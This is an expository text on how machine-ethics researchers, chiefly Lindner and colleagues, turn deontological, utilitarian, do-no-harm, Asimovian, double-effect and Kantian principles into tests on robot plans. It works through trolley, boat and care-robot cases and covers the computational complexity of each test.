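In the switch case, if the lever is pulled, the five survive and the one man dies. If it is left alone, the one man survives and the five die. Each option has a good consequence that the other lacks, so neither dominates and both are permissible. Pushing and not pushing are both permissible in the footbridge case too, because the comparison includes only consequences, not the value of the push itself.

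In the overweight boat case, by contrast, throwing the biggest person overboard saves the other three. Its only bad consequence is that person's death, which is also a consequence of doing nothing. Doing nothing has no good consequences, so throwing the person overboard dominates it, and doing nothing is impermissible under the test.

The utilitarian test gives the same verdict on the boat. An option that dominates another always has a higher total utility, so the option with the highest total is never dominated. The Pareto test therefore permits everything the utilitarian test permits. It is more tolerant because it doesn't weigh different consequences against each other, such as ten injuries against one death.

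That tolerance is also the main objection to the test. Suppose a surgeon can save a patient's life only by amputating a finger. Each option saves something the other loses, so neither dominates, and under the test the surgeon may let the patient die. The patient would be much better off with the operation, but HERA's models do not represent people as such, which Lindner and colleagues list as a limitation. The test therefore compares the finger and the life as unrelated consequences, even though both belong to the same person.

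The verdict also depends on whether the modeller assigns a negative value to an act or to its consequences. If the care robot's lie to Mr Smith is bad because of his false belief, then lying has a bad consequence that honesty lacks, and the test permits both. A deontologist would instead assign the −1 to the lie itself and treat the false belief as neutral. Lying then has good health and nothing bad among its consequences, while honesty has ill health, so lying dominates and the test requires the robot to lie.

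The Pareto test might be more useful alongside the utilitarian test than as a replacement for it. Lindner and colleagues report a 2017 experiment by Kuhnert, Lindner, Bentzen and Ragni in which the two tests disagreed in exactly the cases that participants rated as morally difficult. The results are preliminary, according to the study's title, but they suggest that a robot could treat disagreement between the tests as a sign that a choice is hard.

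### Harm that skipping a step would prevent

Lindner and colleagues also wanted a test for the view that a moral agent should avoid causing harm at all, for which they cite Nevejans's 2016 study *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*. A harm here is any fact with a negative value. The do-no-harm test is:

π is permissible if and only if, for every fact f that is true in sₙ and has u(f) < 0, f is still true at the end of every plan π′ obtained by replacing some of the actions in π with the empty action

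To test a plan for harm, a program runs the plan and lists the bad facts in the final state. It then reruns the plan with some actions left out, once for every possible selection of actions. If a bad fact disappears in any of these runs, the agent caused it and could have avoided it by doing less, so the plan fails. An empty action replaces each skipped action so that the remaining actions still happen at their original times.

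Skipping one action can make a later one impossible. If the tea robot skips its announcement, the precondition for serving Bob does not hold. Under the ordinary rules, the whole sequence would be invalid and the check would have no result. Lindner and colleagues therefore let the program skip any action whose precondition fails and continue with the rest. Benninger replaces such an action with the empty action, which makes clear that timed events still happen at that moment.

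Each trolley case has only one action to skip. If the bystander does not pull the lever, the one man lives, so pulling it fails this test. If the bystander does not push the heavy man, the heavy man lives, so pushing him fails too. Pushing also fails the deontological test, but only because the modeller gave it a value of −1. If that value were 0, pushing would pass the deontological test and still fail this one.

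With longer plans, the program has to try every subset of the actions. Leaving out one action at a time is not enough, as the care robot that gives a patient two lethal drugs illustrates. Leaving out the whole plan is not enough either. Lindner and colleagues consider a plan in which one action removes a harm that existed at the start and another brings it back. Suppose a robot repairs a leaking valve and then knocks it loose again:

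| Actions carried out | Patient given drug A, then drug B | Valve repaired, then knocked loose |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Dead | Leaking |
| Only the earlier one | Dead | Sound |
| Only the later one | Dead | Leaking |
| Neither | Alive | Leaking |

In the drug case, the harm disappears only if the robot leaves out both actions, while in the valve case it disappears only if the robot makes the repair and leaves out the blow. Comparing the valve plan with doing nothing would reveal no harm, since the valve leaks either way. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 do-no-harm rule would permit the valve plan because it accepts harm in the final state that was already there at the start.

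If the robot knocks the valve loose twice, so that either blow would have been enough, the two difficulties combine. Skipping any single action leaves a leak, and so does skipping all three. The test reveals the harm only when the robot skips both blows but still makes the repair. A plan of ten actions has 1,024 subsets, so checking them all can be slow.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler test that involves no skipping. It counts a bad fact as caused if the fact is true in the final state and is an effect of some action in the plan. This handles both the drugs and the valve easily. But it would permit the pull as described earlier, because pulling only moves the lever, and the trolley's advance kills the man. The paper uses a planning format without timed events, so it lists the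 death as a direct effect of the pull, which therefore fails the test.

The two versions can also disagree about a harm that would have happened anyway. If the biggest person on the boat would die even without being thrown overboard, the skipping test permits the throw. Krarup and colleagues' test forbids it if the modeller has listed the death among the effects of throwing.

### The objection that inaction always passes

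An empty plan passes the do-no-harm test whatever the final state, because it has no actions whose omission could have prevented a harm. If the bystander at the switch does nothing, five people die, but by this test the bystander has not caused their deaths. Defenders can answer that the test only limits what an agent may do and does not require the plans it permits. But the test also forbids pulling the switch, so letting the five die is the only permitted option.

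*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) includes the objection that do-no-harm gives no clear guidance where harm is inevitable. This formal version does give clear guidance in such cases, which is always to do nothing. Doing nothing is sometimes right, as when a surgeon is unsure which of two patients needs the operation and should not pick one at random. But a rescue robot that followed this as a general policy could not do its job.

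It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing. On Foot's view, the tram driver kills somebody whether or not he steers, but a modeller could describe his task the same way as the bystander's, with steering in place of the lever and the tram's advance as a timed event. A driver who does not steer then has an empty plan, and the test permits running over five people. The same problem arises with a driverless car that is already moving when the task begins. A modeller who counts the car's continued motion as something the car does has to include driving on as an action with its own effects.

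### Harm that another plan would have prevented

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being and also forbids it to let a human being come to harm by doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues base a stricter test on it:

π is permissible if and only if, for every fact f that is true in sₙ and has u(f) < 0, there is no alternative plan whose final state lacks f

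The test now compares the plan with anything else the agent could have done, rather than with parts of the plan itself. Standing by now fails at the switch, because pulling the lever would have saved the five. Pulling the lever also fails, because standing by would have saved the one man. Both options fail at the footbridge for the same reason, so the test permits nothing in either case. The number of people makes no difference because the test considers each harm separately, even when avoiding one death means that five other people die.

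These verdicts depend on what counts as an alternative plan. Strictly, a plan must reach the goal, which for the bystander is that the five survive, and every sequence of actions that does so kills the one man. If only these sequences counted as alternatives, his death would be unavoidable and the pull would pass the test. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the pull fails, so doing nothing must count as an alternative even though it doesn't reach the goal.

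They also prove that every plan that passes the Asimovian test passes the do-no-harm test. A plan with no bad facts in its final state passes the do-no-harm test automatically. If there are bad facts, passing the Asimovian test means that the agent could not have avoided any of them by acting differently. Skipping some of the plan's actions is one way of acting differently, so it would not have avoided any of them, and the plan passes the do-no-harm test.

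The step that leaves out some of a plan's actions needs the broad meaning of "alternative plan", which includes plans that miss the goal, because a plan with actions left out often misses it. If only plans that reach the goal counted as alternatives, pulling the lever would pass the Asimovian test and fail do-no-harm, so it would be false that every plan passing the Asimovian test also passes do-no-harm. The converse is false on either meaning, since leaving the lever alone passes do-no-harm and fails the Asimovian test.

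The Asimovian test works well in the boat case. The biggest person dies whatever the crew does, so that death doesn't count against the crew. The deaths of the other three are avoidable, so the test permits throwing the biggest person overboard and forbids doing nothing. A plan passes only if it avoids every harm that the agent could have avoided. This requirement is reasonable when one plan can avoid all those harms, but no plan can pass when avoiding one harm means accepting another.

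Even a minor harm can create that conflict. In a 2014 experiment, Winfield, Blum and Liu used a robot to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from entering a dangerous area. It moved in front of them, which turned them away but caused them slight discomfort. If a modeller gives the discomfort a value of −0.1, the Asimovian test forbids the rescue, because the robot could have avoided the discomfort by staying where it was. It also forbids staying there, because the person would then come to avoidable harm. When two people were equally far away, the robot could switch back and forth between them and save neither. The test would not help it choose, because saving either one leaves an avoidable harm to the other.

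*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a way round this. In its example, a person is heading for a dangerous place, and a robot's planner suggests several points where the robot could step in. A simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a separate program uses Asimov's laws to rank the options instead of accepting or rejecting them. The robot can then take the least bad option, so it always has something to do. The ranking also treats slight discomfort as much less bad than a serious accident. To rank the options at the switch, though, the program would need to count five deaths as worse than one. If it does this by adding up the harms, ten injuries can again equal one death.

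## The principle of double effect as a test on plans

Of the five tests above, only the deontological test matches the common view that the bystander may pull the lever but not push the man, and it does so only because the modeller gave the push a value of −1. The principle of double effect bases the distinction on whether the harm is a means or a side effect, which a program can work out from the description.

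### The five conditions

Catholic moral theologians developed Aquinas's remarks on self-defence into a list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. A person may perform an action with a good and a bad effect if the action is good or indifferent in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect does not produce the good one, and there is a proportionately grave reason to permit it. Lindner and colleagues divide the condition about intention into two and restate the list for plans. A plan π with final state sₙ is permissible if and only if:

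1. No action in π has a negative value.
2. At least one goal fact has a positive value.
3. No goal fact has a negative value.
4. No bad fact in sₙ is a means to a goal fact.
5. u(sₙ) > 0.

Condition 1 is the deontological test. Conditions 2 and 3 test the agent's intentions, assuming that the agent intends the goal. Lindner and colleagues also use condition 4 alone, as the do-no-instrumental-harm test. Condition 5 resembles the utilitarian test but is weaker, because the final state has to be good overall but need not be the best the agent could reach.

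"If and only if" is a stronger claim than the doctrine usually makes. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, takes the classic principle to establish only that the particular evil an action causes does not make it wrong. The action might still be wrong for another reason, such as breaking a promise. A plan that breaks a promise can pass all five conditions if the modeller left the promise out of the model.

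The list also lacks a requirement found in older versions of the principle, that an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Suppose the lever has a third position that sends the trolley down an empty track. Using it leads to a state worth 6, since nobody dies. Sending the trolley towards the one man leads to a state worth 4, which is still positive, so the double-effect test permits it even though his death is avoidable. The utilitarian and Pareto tests would both reject that plan because they compare it with the alternatives.

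### Deleting an effect

To decide what counts as a means, the program deletes an effect from the plan and works out what would then have happened:

A fact f is a means to a goal fact g if and only if g is true in sₙ, and g is false at the end of some plan π′ obtained by deleting the effect f from some of the actions in π

Deleting one effect of an action is a finer change than skipping the action. Suppose a robot lights a fire to warm a room, and the fire also fills the room with smoke. If the robot doesn't light the fire, both the warmth and the smoke disappear, so the robot caused the smoke. If the program deletes only the smoke, the room still gets warm, so the smoke was a side effect.

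The words "some of the actions" matter when an effect occurs more than once. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, an agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle to see an object. Each action lights the room. If the program deletes that effect from only one of them, the other still lights the room and the object stays visible. The program has to delete the effect from both actions to find that the light was a means.

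The program has to try deleting every combination of occurrences, because deleting them all at once can make them seem irrelevant when they are not. Suppose that pressing a button causes a timed event that toggles a light and then releases the button. If an agent presses the button twice, the light ends as it began. It also ends as it began if the program deletes both presses, but it ends in the other state if the program deletes only one.

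A simpler definition would avoid all these trials, but Lindner and colleagues object that it can count an effect as a means when it isn't one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) sketched this definition for planning programs in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. It makes one effect a means to another if the first is a precondition of an action and a later action produces the second. In the tea robot example, Bob's wanting tea is a precondition of serving him, and a later action gives Alice her tea, so the definition makes Bob's desire a means to Alice's tea. Yet if the program deletes Bob's desire, he goes without tea and Alice still gets hers.

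A plan can pass the do-no-harm test and still fail the do-no-instrumental-harm test, even though the second test rules out fewer harms. Lindner and colleagues show this with an abstract example that fits the following story. A care robot bruises a patient while taking blood and ticks "bruised" on a form. An inspector then checks whether the form matches the patient, and the inspection bruises the patient whether or not the robot did. The robot's goal is for the form to match. If the program deletes the robot's bruise but leaves the tick, the form is wrong when the inspector checks it, so the bruise is a means to the goal and the plan fails the do-no-instrumental-harm test. But the patient would have ended up bruised even if the robot had done nothing, so the do-no-harm test permits the plan.

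Temporary harms cause a more practical problem, because the test covers only bad facts in the final state. Suppose a robot locks a wandering patient in a bedroom so that it can carry hot pans along the corridor, and then unlocks the door. The plan passes because nobody is locked in at the end. The remedy for the cold flats, adding a fact that stays true (here "the patient has been locked in"), is not enough in this case. If the program deletes the new fact, the door is still locked while the robot carries the pans, so the new fact counts as a side effect. To get the right answer, the modeller must also make carrying the pans depend on the new fact.

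### The verdicts on the two trolley cases

Pulling the lever meets all five conditions. The pull has a value of 0. The goal, that the five are alive, is worth 5, and no part of it is bad. The man's death is not a means to the goal, and the final state is worth 4.

Pushing the man meets the two conditions on the goal, and its final state is also worth 4. But the push has a value of −1, which breaks condition 1. If the program deletes "dead on the track" from the effects of the push, the man stays on the bridge and the five die, which breaks condition 4. Lindner and colleagues point out that the program can give two reasons for its verdict. The plan would still fail the test for the second reason if the modeller had valued the push at 0.

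Doing nothing is harder to judge. It uses no harm as a means, since it reaches no goal, but it ends in a state worth −4, so condition 5, read literally, makes it impermissible in both cases. The bystander on the bridge then has no permissible option. Few defenders of the doctrine would accept that, because they use it to decide when someone may cause harm. Lindner and colleagues note in their summary of HERA's results that the principle does not apply to refraining, but they also write that it permits the bystander to leave the lever alone.

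Another weakness of condition 5 is that the sum includes people the plan does not affect. Suppose the five are on the side track and the one man on the main track, and the bystander diverts the trolley to save him. The final state is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the plan fails. If the modeller adds ten people safe in a café, each worth 1, the final state is worth 6 and the plan passes. HERA's version avoids this by adding up only the consequences the action causes.

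With doing nothing judged by the letter of the definition, the six tests that Lindner and colleagues define for plans give these verdicts:

| Test | Pull the lever | Leave the lever alone | Push the man | Leave the man alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
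| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

### When the harm is too close to the means

The verdict on the push holds only if the model treats the man's position and his death as a single fact. HERA's model of the overweight boat separates a person's position from their death, since the other three survive whenever the crew throws the biggest person overboard, whether or not that person dies.

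HERA's double-effect test permits the throw because it does not cause the biggest person's death, which would have happened anyway. But the equations would permit the throw even if it did cause the death. Suppose a helicopter could have lifted only the biggest person off the boat before it sank. The throw would then cause the death, but the death would still play no part in saving the others, and the caused consequences would add up to −1 + 3 = 2, which is still positive. The test would therefore permit the crew to kill someone who would otherwise have lived, because saving the others required only that the person leave the boat.

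The principle of double effect faces what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what the agent does on purpose that calling them side effects seems dishonest, and it is hard to say how close is too close. In a traditional pair of cases described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Catholic moralists forbid an abortion that would save a pregnant woman's life but permit a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman with cancer, though it also kills the fetus. Critics answer that the death is a side effect in both operations, or else a means in both. The encyclopedia reports that no clear solution to the problem has emerged.

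Warren Quinn proposed dropping the question of whether the agent intends the harm itself. On his account, agency is "direct" when the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and they are harmed as a result. The man on the bridge is a victim of direct agency even if the bystander needed only his weight. The biggest person on the boat seems to be one too, since the crew deliberately does something to that person that saves the others. If so, separating facts in the model would make no difference.

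Quinn's account also covers cases that people want to permit. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades deliberately involves himself in something that kills him. Defenders of double effect usually call his death a side effect. Shelly Kagan replied that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, everyone would say that the shover intended the harm. In a planning task, the two plans can have the same facts, with the soldier's body on the grenade, the soldier dead and his comrades alive. A modeller who separates these facts so that the sacrifice passes condition 4 will also let the shove pass, unless the description includes the soldier's consent.

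Quinn thought that direct agency could be justified, but only by a greater benefit. Condition 4, however, forbids using harm as a means no matter how great the benefit. A surgeon may be able to save a patient's life only by amputating an infected finger. If the program deletes the loss of the finger, the infection stays and the patient dies, so the loss is a means and the test forbids the operation. According to the encyclopedia, it is a misunderstanding of the doctrine to think that causing harm as a means is always wrong, and one of its examples is amputation. A modeller could soften condition 4 by requiring, for example, that the benefit be ten times any harm that serves as a means. That would permit the operation, but someone would have to choose the ratio.

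### The loop

The planning task for the switch needs only small changes to represent Thomson's loop case, in which the one man's body keeps the trolley from coming round to the five. The trolley's advance now happens at moments 1, 2 and 3, and these effects replace the old effect of the trolley on the left track:

- If the trolley is on the left track, it reaches the one man and he dies.
- If the trolley has reached the one man and he is alive, it rolls on and the five die.

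As in the footbridge model, the man's death stands for the collision that stops the trolley. If the bystander pulls the lever, the trolley enters the left track at moment 1 and kills the man at moment 2. At moment 3 he is dead, so the trolley goes no further. The final state is worth 4, as before.

The man's death is now what saves the five, but it is not a means under Lindner and colleagues' definition. The program may delete effects only from actions in the plan, which contains only the agent's own actions. The bystander's one action moves the lever. The trolley's advance kills the man, but it is a timed event, so the program has nothing to delete. Pulling the lever therefore passes condition 4 and the whole double-effect test. The program also has nothing to delete in the ordinary switch case, so it reaches the expected verdict there without testing whether the death is a means.

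A preliminary definition in their 2018 workshop paper would work differently, because the deleted effect may belong to either the agent's action or a timed event. In the loop case, if the program deletes the man's death from the effects of the trolley's advance, he is alive at moment 3, the trolley rolls on and the five die. His death is therefore a means to saving them, and the pull is impermissible. In the ordinary switch case, the same deletion leaves the five alive, so the pull passes for the right reason. But the formal definitions in both papers mention only the actions in the plan.

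The narrower definition may appeal to someone who agrees with Thomson that the bystander may pull the lever in the loop. But it also permits bombing civilians to break the enemy's morale, the case that the doctrine most famously condemns. Suppose the pilot's only action makes a bomb fall, a timed event kills the civilians when it lands, and a second timed event breaks the enemy's morale if the civilians are dead. If the modeller treats the pilot's action as neutral and a broken enemy as worth more than the lives, the plan passes all five conditions. The same problem arises in the footbridge case. If the push only puts the man on the track and the trolley kills him a moment later, his death is no longer a means, and the plan fails only because the push has a value of −1.

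The wider definition forbids too much. Suppose a patient dies of an illness that nobody could have cured, and a surgeon uses the patient's heart to save somebody else. If the program deletes the death, there is no heart to transplant, so the death counts as a means and the transplant is impermissible. A modeller could combine the two checks and forbid a harm only if it is a means on the wider definition and would not have happened if the agent had skipped some actions. That would forbid the pull in the loop and the bombing, and permit the transplant.

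Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to deal with cases like the loop. Kamm distinguishes doing something in order to bring about an effect from doing it because the effect will occur. For example, a host might give a party only because the guests will feel indebted and help to clean up, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Similarly, the bystander in the loop turns the trolley in order to get it away from the five. The bystander does this only because the man will stop the trolley from coming round again, but does not aim at his being hit.

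Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that the doctrine permits such actions as long as the agent does not explicitly intend the harm, and that their own version of double effect covers it. A planning program cannot easily draw Kamm's distinction, because its only record of what the agent intends is the goal. If a modeller simply dropped condition 4, the pull in the loop case would pass, but so would bombing civilians to break morale, because the goal includes the broken morale and not the deaths.

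### Other ways of programming the principle

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. In their trolley simulations, two people are on the main track. The program derives the agent's intention to save them from its knowledge of the situation and its correct belief that it ought to save them. The action must also not be forbidden, and its net benefit must exceed a threshold, which they set at 0.5, with a death counted as −1. The program permits the switch and rejects the push, which fails only the condition on means.

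To test for a means, their program removes everything in the description that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. This is close to Thomson's idea of imagining the one person vanishes. The test gives the expected answer in the bridge case however the modeller describes the man's death, because without the man nothing stops the trolley. It also counts the man as a means in the loop case, even though the trolley kills him.

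The removal is too crude when the harm and the benefit involve the same thing. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example of breaking a window with a bat, removing the things involved in the blow also removes the window. Similarly, if a drug cures a patient but causes nausea, removing the patient also removes the cure, so the nausea can count as a means even though it does nothing to help. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also list a condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but they leave it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about the agent's preferences.

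*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) presents a program that identifies causes by following the chain of events and effects that actually occurred. It avoids defining a cause by what would have happened otherwise, because that definition can miss real causes. If Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, she caused it to break, even if Billy would have broken it had she not thrown. The program still has to consider what would have happened in order to decide whether one event prevented another.

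In Berreby and colleagues' model, an event is undesirable if it ends something people have a right to, such as being alive. An action is impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event or causes a desirable one. The push leads to a crash that kills the man, and this crash prevents the crash into the five, so the push is impermissible. At the switch, the lever itself takes the train off the main track, and the crash on the side track prevents nothing. Berreby and colleagues treat pushing as neutral in itself, so they reach the usual verdict without the −1 that Lindner and colleagues assign to it.

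This model also has trouble with closeness, because it classes whole events as undesirable. Suppose a single explosion destroys a weapons factory and kills people living nearby. The explosion is undesirable because of the deaths, and it prevents attacks that the weapons would have made possible, so under this model a pilot who aimed only at the factory acts impermissibly. The modeller can avoid this result by describing the destruction and the deaths as separate events.

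Berreby and colleagues wanted to keep moral judgements out of the description of the world. They criticise an earlier program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya because its rules for each story already labelled the killing as intentional or unintentional, so it was bound to reject the push. In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming* (2017), Pereira and Saptawijaya instead use counterfactual reasoning, so a program can check whether the five would have survived if the man had not died. They also tested the approach on classic moral principles and examples, using a prototype described in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* (2017).

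Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, look at how an action affects people rather than at harmful facts. Their models list the people concerned and which consequences benefit or harm them. If the action treats someone as a means, it must also treat that person as an end, so one of the agent's goals must benefit them. On one reading, the action treats people as means only if the way it affects them helps to bring about a goal. On a stricter reading, it treats everyone it affects as a means. The push fails on both readings, while the pull fails only on the stricter one, because the man on the side track gains nothing from the bystander's goal.

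The Kantian test can forbid a plan that harms nobody. Suppose a care robot compliments one resident only because another resident enjoys hearing it. The double-effect test allows the compliment, but the Kantian test forbids it because the first resident's pleasure is not among the robot's goals. Some readers will find this too strict, and others will think it is exactly what Kant meant by using people. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their models cannot satisfactorily handle one of Kant's own cases. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) deals with Kant's other well-known formula, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow.

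### Whether intentions matter

Thomson came to reject the doctrine's claim that intention affects whether an act is permissible. In an essay on assisted suicide, Thomson imagines a dying patient in pain who needs a drug that will also be lethal, and whose only available doctor would inject it in order to cause death. The doctrine forbids this doctor to give the injection, so the patient must go on suffering because of the doctor's state of mind, which Thomson thought could not be right.

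Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), explains why the doctrine can still seem right. People use moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge how somebody reached a decision. Intentions matter a great deal when judging the person, but someone deciding whether to drop a bomb needs to know what the bomb will do and whether that justifies the deaths. Scanlon holds that destroying a weapons factory can justify civilian deaths that breaking morale cannot, so if a raid would only break morale, killing civilians is wrong whatever the pilot intends.

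The objection applies to conditions 2 and 3. Suppose the bystander at the switch hates the man on the side track, and the goal in the description is the man's death. Everything else is the same, and the final state is still worth 4. The plan fails because its only goal fact has a value of −1. Thomson and Scanlon could say that this is a bad person doing something permissible. If a robot refused to pull the lever on these grounds, five people would die because of what the robot's goal happened to be.

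Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that intentions can make this kind of difference. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. By their test, only that car's action violates double effect. They conclude that nobody can verify that a system complies without access to its intentions, so people cannot verify a system they can observe only from outside. The example gives a good reason to keep the dog-killing car off the road, since it will hit dogs that it could have avoided. But that is a judgement about the car, which was still right to hit the dog if the only alternative was hitting a person.

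Condition 4 is less exposed to the objection, because the program uses the causal structure of the plan to work out what is a means. Suppose a raid will destroy a factory and kill civilians, and either result would be enough to end the war. If the program deletes the deaths, the war still ends, so the deaths are a side effect. The verdict is the same whether the pilot hopes to kill civilians or dreads it, and the pilot doesn't have to examine their own motives.

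A critic can ask why the causal structure should matter if the intention does not. One answer, from Quinn, is that there is something especially objectionable about making people serve a purpose that harms them. The loop case is hard for this answer, because the man there serves the bystander's purpose only because of an extra stretch of track. Anyone who thinks the bystander may pull the lever in the loop case has to deny that being used makes a decisive difference, or explain why it does not in this case.

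Defenders can also appeal to common opinion. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a 2007 study by Hauser and colleagues, in which many people judged a series of dilemmas in line with double effect, whatever their background. But people's moral views may influence what they call a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. People who disapprove are more inclined to say that this person killed the workman intentionally, although his death plays the same causal role as the death in the standard switch case.

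A planning program does not have this bias when it computes whether something is a means. It classes the workman's death as a side effect, and if the flower is worth 0.1 and his death −1, it rejects the plan because the final state is worth −0.9. The modeller might still be biased, since somebody who already disapproves of a plan may be more likely to write a death and its useful cause as a single fact.

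## The cost of a verdict and the search for a plan that passes

Trying every combination of skipped actions or deleted effects takes time, and so does checking whether the agent could have reached a better outcome. Lindner and colleagues worked out how the computation each test requires grows with the size of the problem. Slow tests matter even more when a planner has to find a permissible plan, because it may have to judge thousands of candidates.

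### How to measure the cost

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows as the input gets longer. A problem is in the class P if a program can always solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Checking a list for negative numbers is in P, because a list twice as long takes twice as long to check.

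The class NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. One example is whether a half-filled sudoku has a solution, since a completed grid proves that the answer is "yes". The class co-NP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including all the problems in NP and co-NP.

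A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves co-NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time. The known methods take exponential time on the hardest inputs, so adding one action to a plan may double the running time.

Lindner and colleagues asked how hard it is to decide whether each test permits a given plan:

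| Test | Difficulty | What a program may have to go through |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Linear in the plan's length | Each action, once |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | Every selection of actions to skip |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | Every selection of places to delete a bad effect |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | The same, plus four quick checks |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | Every outcome the agent could bring about |
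| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | The same, for each harm in turn |

### Why it is hard to check for harm

A plan of 20 actions has 1,048,576 possible selections of actions to skip, counting the one that skips nothing. If the plan fails the do-no-harm test, the bad fact and the actions to skip form a short proof, because the program can confirm with a single run that skipping those actions removes the harm. That puts the problem in co-NP. If the plan passes, there is no obvious short proof, because every selection has to leave the harm in place.

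A problem with many selections can still be easy, since a clever method might avoid going through them all. Lindner and colleagues show that any such method for this problem would also solve 3SAT, which is NP-complete. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether some setting of a group of switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition can be met in any of three ways, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or switch 4 is off".

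They turn the puzzle into a plan. All the switches start in the off position. There is also a fact b, which one can read as "the alarm works". It is false at the start, and the only bad fact in the task is that b is false, with a value of −1. The plan consists of these actions, in this order:

- For each switch, an action that turns it on.
- For each condition, an action that ticks the condition if the switches meet it.
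- An action G, which achieves the goal and also makes b true if every condition has a tick.
- An action B, which makes b false.

The full plan ends with a broken alarm, so the program must check whether skipping some actions would have left the alarm working. It must skip B, which breaks the alarm, and keep G, the only action that can repair it. G repairs the alarm only if every condition has a tick. The program can still choose which switch actions to skip, and each choice gives one setting of the switches. The alarm therefore works at the end of some run if and only if some setting solves the puzzle.

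Suppose the puzzle has three switches and two conditions. The first is that at least one switch is on, and the second is that at least one is off. The full plan turns all three on, so the second condition gets no tick. If the program skips one switch action and B, both conditions get a tick and G repairs the alarm. The harm was avoidable, so the plan is impermissible. If the puzzle had no solution, the plan would be permissible. A fast program for the do-no-harm test could therefore also tell quickly whether a puzzle has a solution.

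The proof in the 2019 paper mistakenly has G make b false, as does Lindner and colleagues' 2018 workshop version. Nothing could then make b true, so every plan of this kind would pass whether or not the puzzle had a solution. The argument works if G makes b true instead. The proof's final statement should also be that permissibility, not impermissibility, is co-NP-hard.

The proof for the do-no-instrumental-harm test is similar, but it uses deleted effects instead of skipped actions. In practice this test often takes much less computation. To check whether a bruise was a means, the program only has to consider the actions that cause it. If three of the 20 actions do, there are seven ways to delete the bruise from one or more of them. The number of ways becomes large only when a plan produces the same bad fact many times. The double-effect test is equally hard because it includes the do-no-instrumental-harm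 test as its fourth condition.

### Why it is harder to check for something better

The utilitarian test is harder still. Any planning task can be extended with a lamp that the robot can switch on at any time and a bell that it can ring only after achieving the task's original goal. A lit lamp and a rung bell are worth 1 each, and everything else is worth 0. A plan that only switches on the lamp leads to a state worth 1. If the robot could also achieve the original goal, it could ring the bell and reach a state worth 2, so the plan would fail the test. Judging this one-action plan therefore requires finding out whether the original task has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

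The length of a plan therefore doesn't indicate how much computation the utilitarian test needs. A plan with one action has only one set of actions to skip, but the better alternative may be a completely different and very long plan. A task with 30 true-or-false variables has more than a billion possible states, and the shortest plan that reaches the best one may pass through a large share of the others.

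The Asimovian test has the same difficulty. For each bad fact at the end of the plan, Lindner and colleagues use a planner to search for any plan that ends without it, even one that misses the original goal. Even doing nothing can be hard to judge, because if the only harm is an unachieved goal, inaction fails the test exactly when some plan could achieve that goal.

An earlier analysis, *On the computational complexity of action evaluations*, put consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes and found only hedonism to be simpler. Lindner and colleagues' result differs because their deontological test uses values that a person has already put on every action, which makes it fast. A program that had to work out for itself whether an action breaks a duty would have much more to compute.

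### What this means for short plans

These results describe the hardest cases. In each trolley case, the do-no-harm test needs only two runs, one with the action and one without. A program making 100,000 runs a second would need about ten seconds to try every selection of actions from a 20-action plan and about 127 days for a 40-action plan.

Many long plans also take few runs to judge. If the final state contains no bad facts, the plan passes after one run. If the harm disappears when the agent does nothing, the plan fails after two. Plans that end with a harm the agent could not have avoided take many runs, because the program must try every selection before it can pass them.

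Even then, a program can often leave out actions that have no influence on the harm. Suppose a hospital robot carries out 20 actions in each of two wards, and nothing it does in one ward affects the other. A harm in one ward can depend only on the 20 actions there, so the program can check the wards separately with about two million runs instead of more than a trillion. Someone could also translate the do-no-harm check into a puzzle like 3SAT and run a SAT solver, a program that can solve many large puzzles of this kind that arise in practice.

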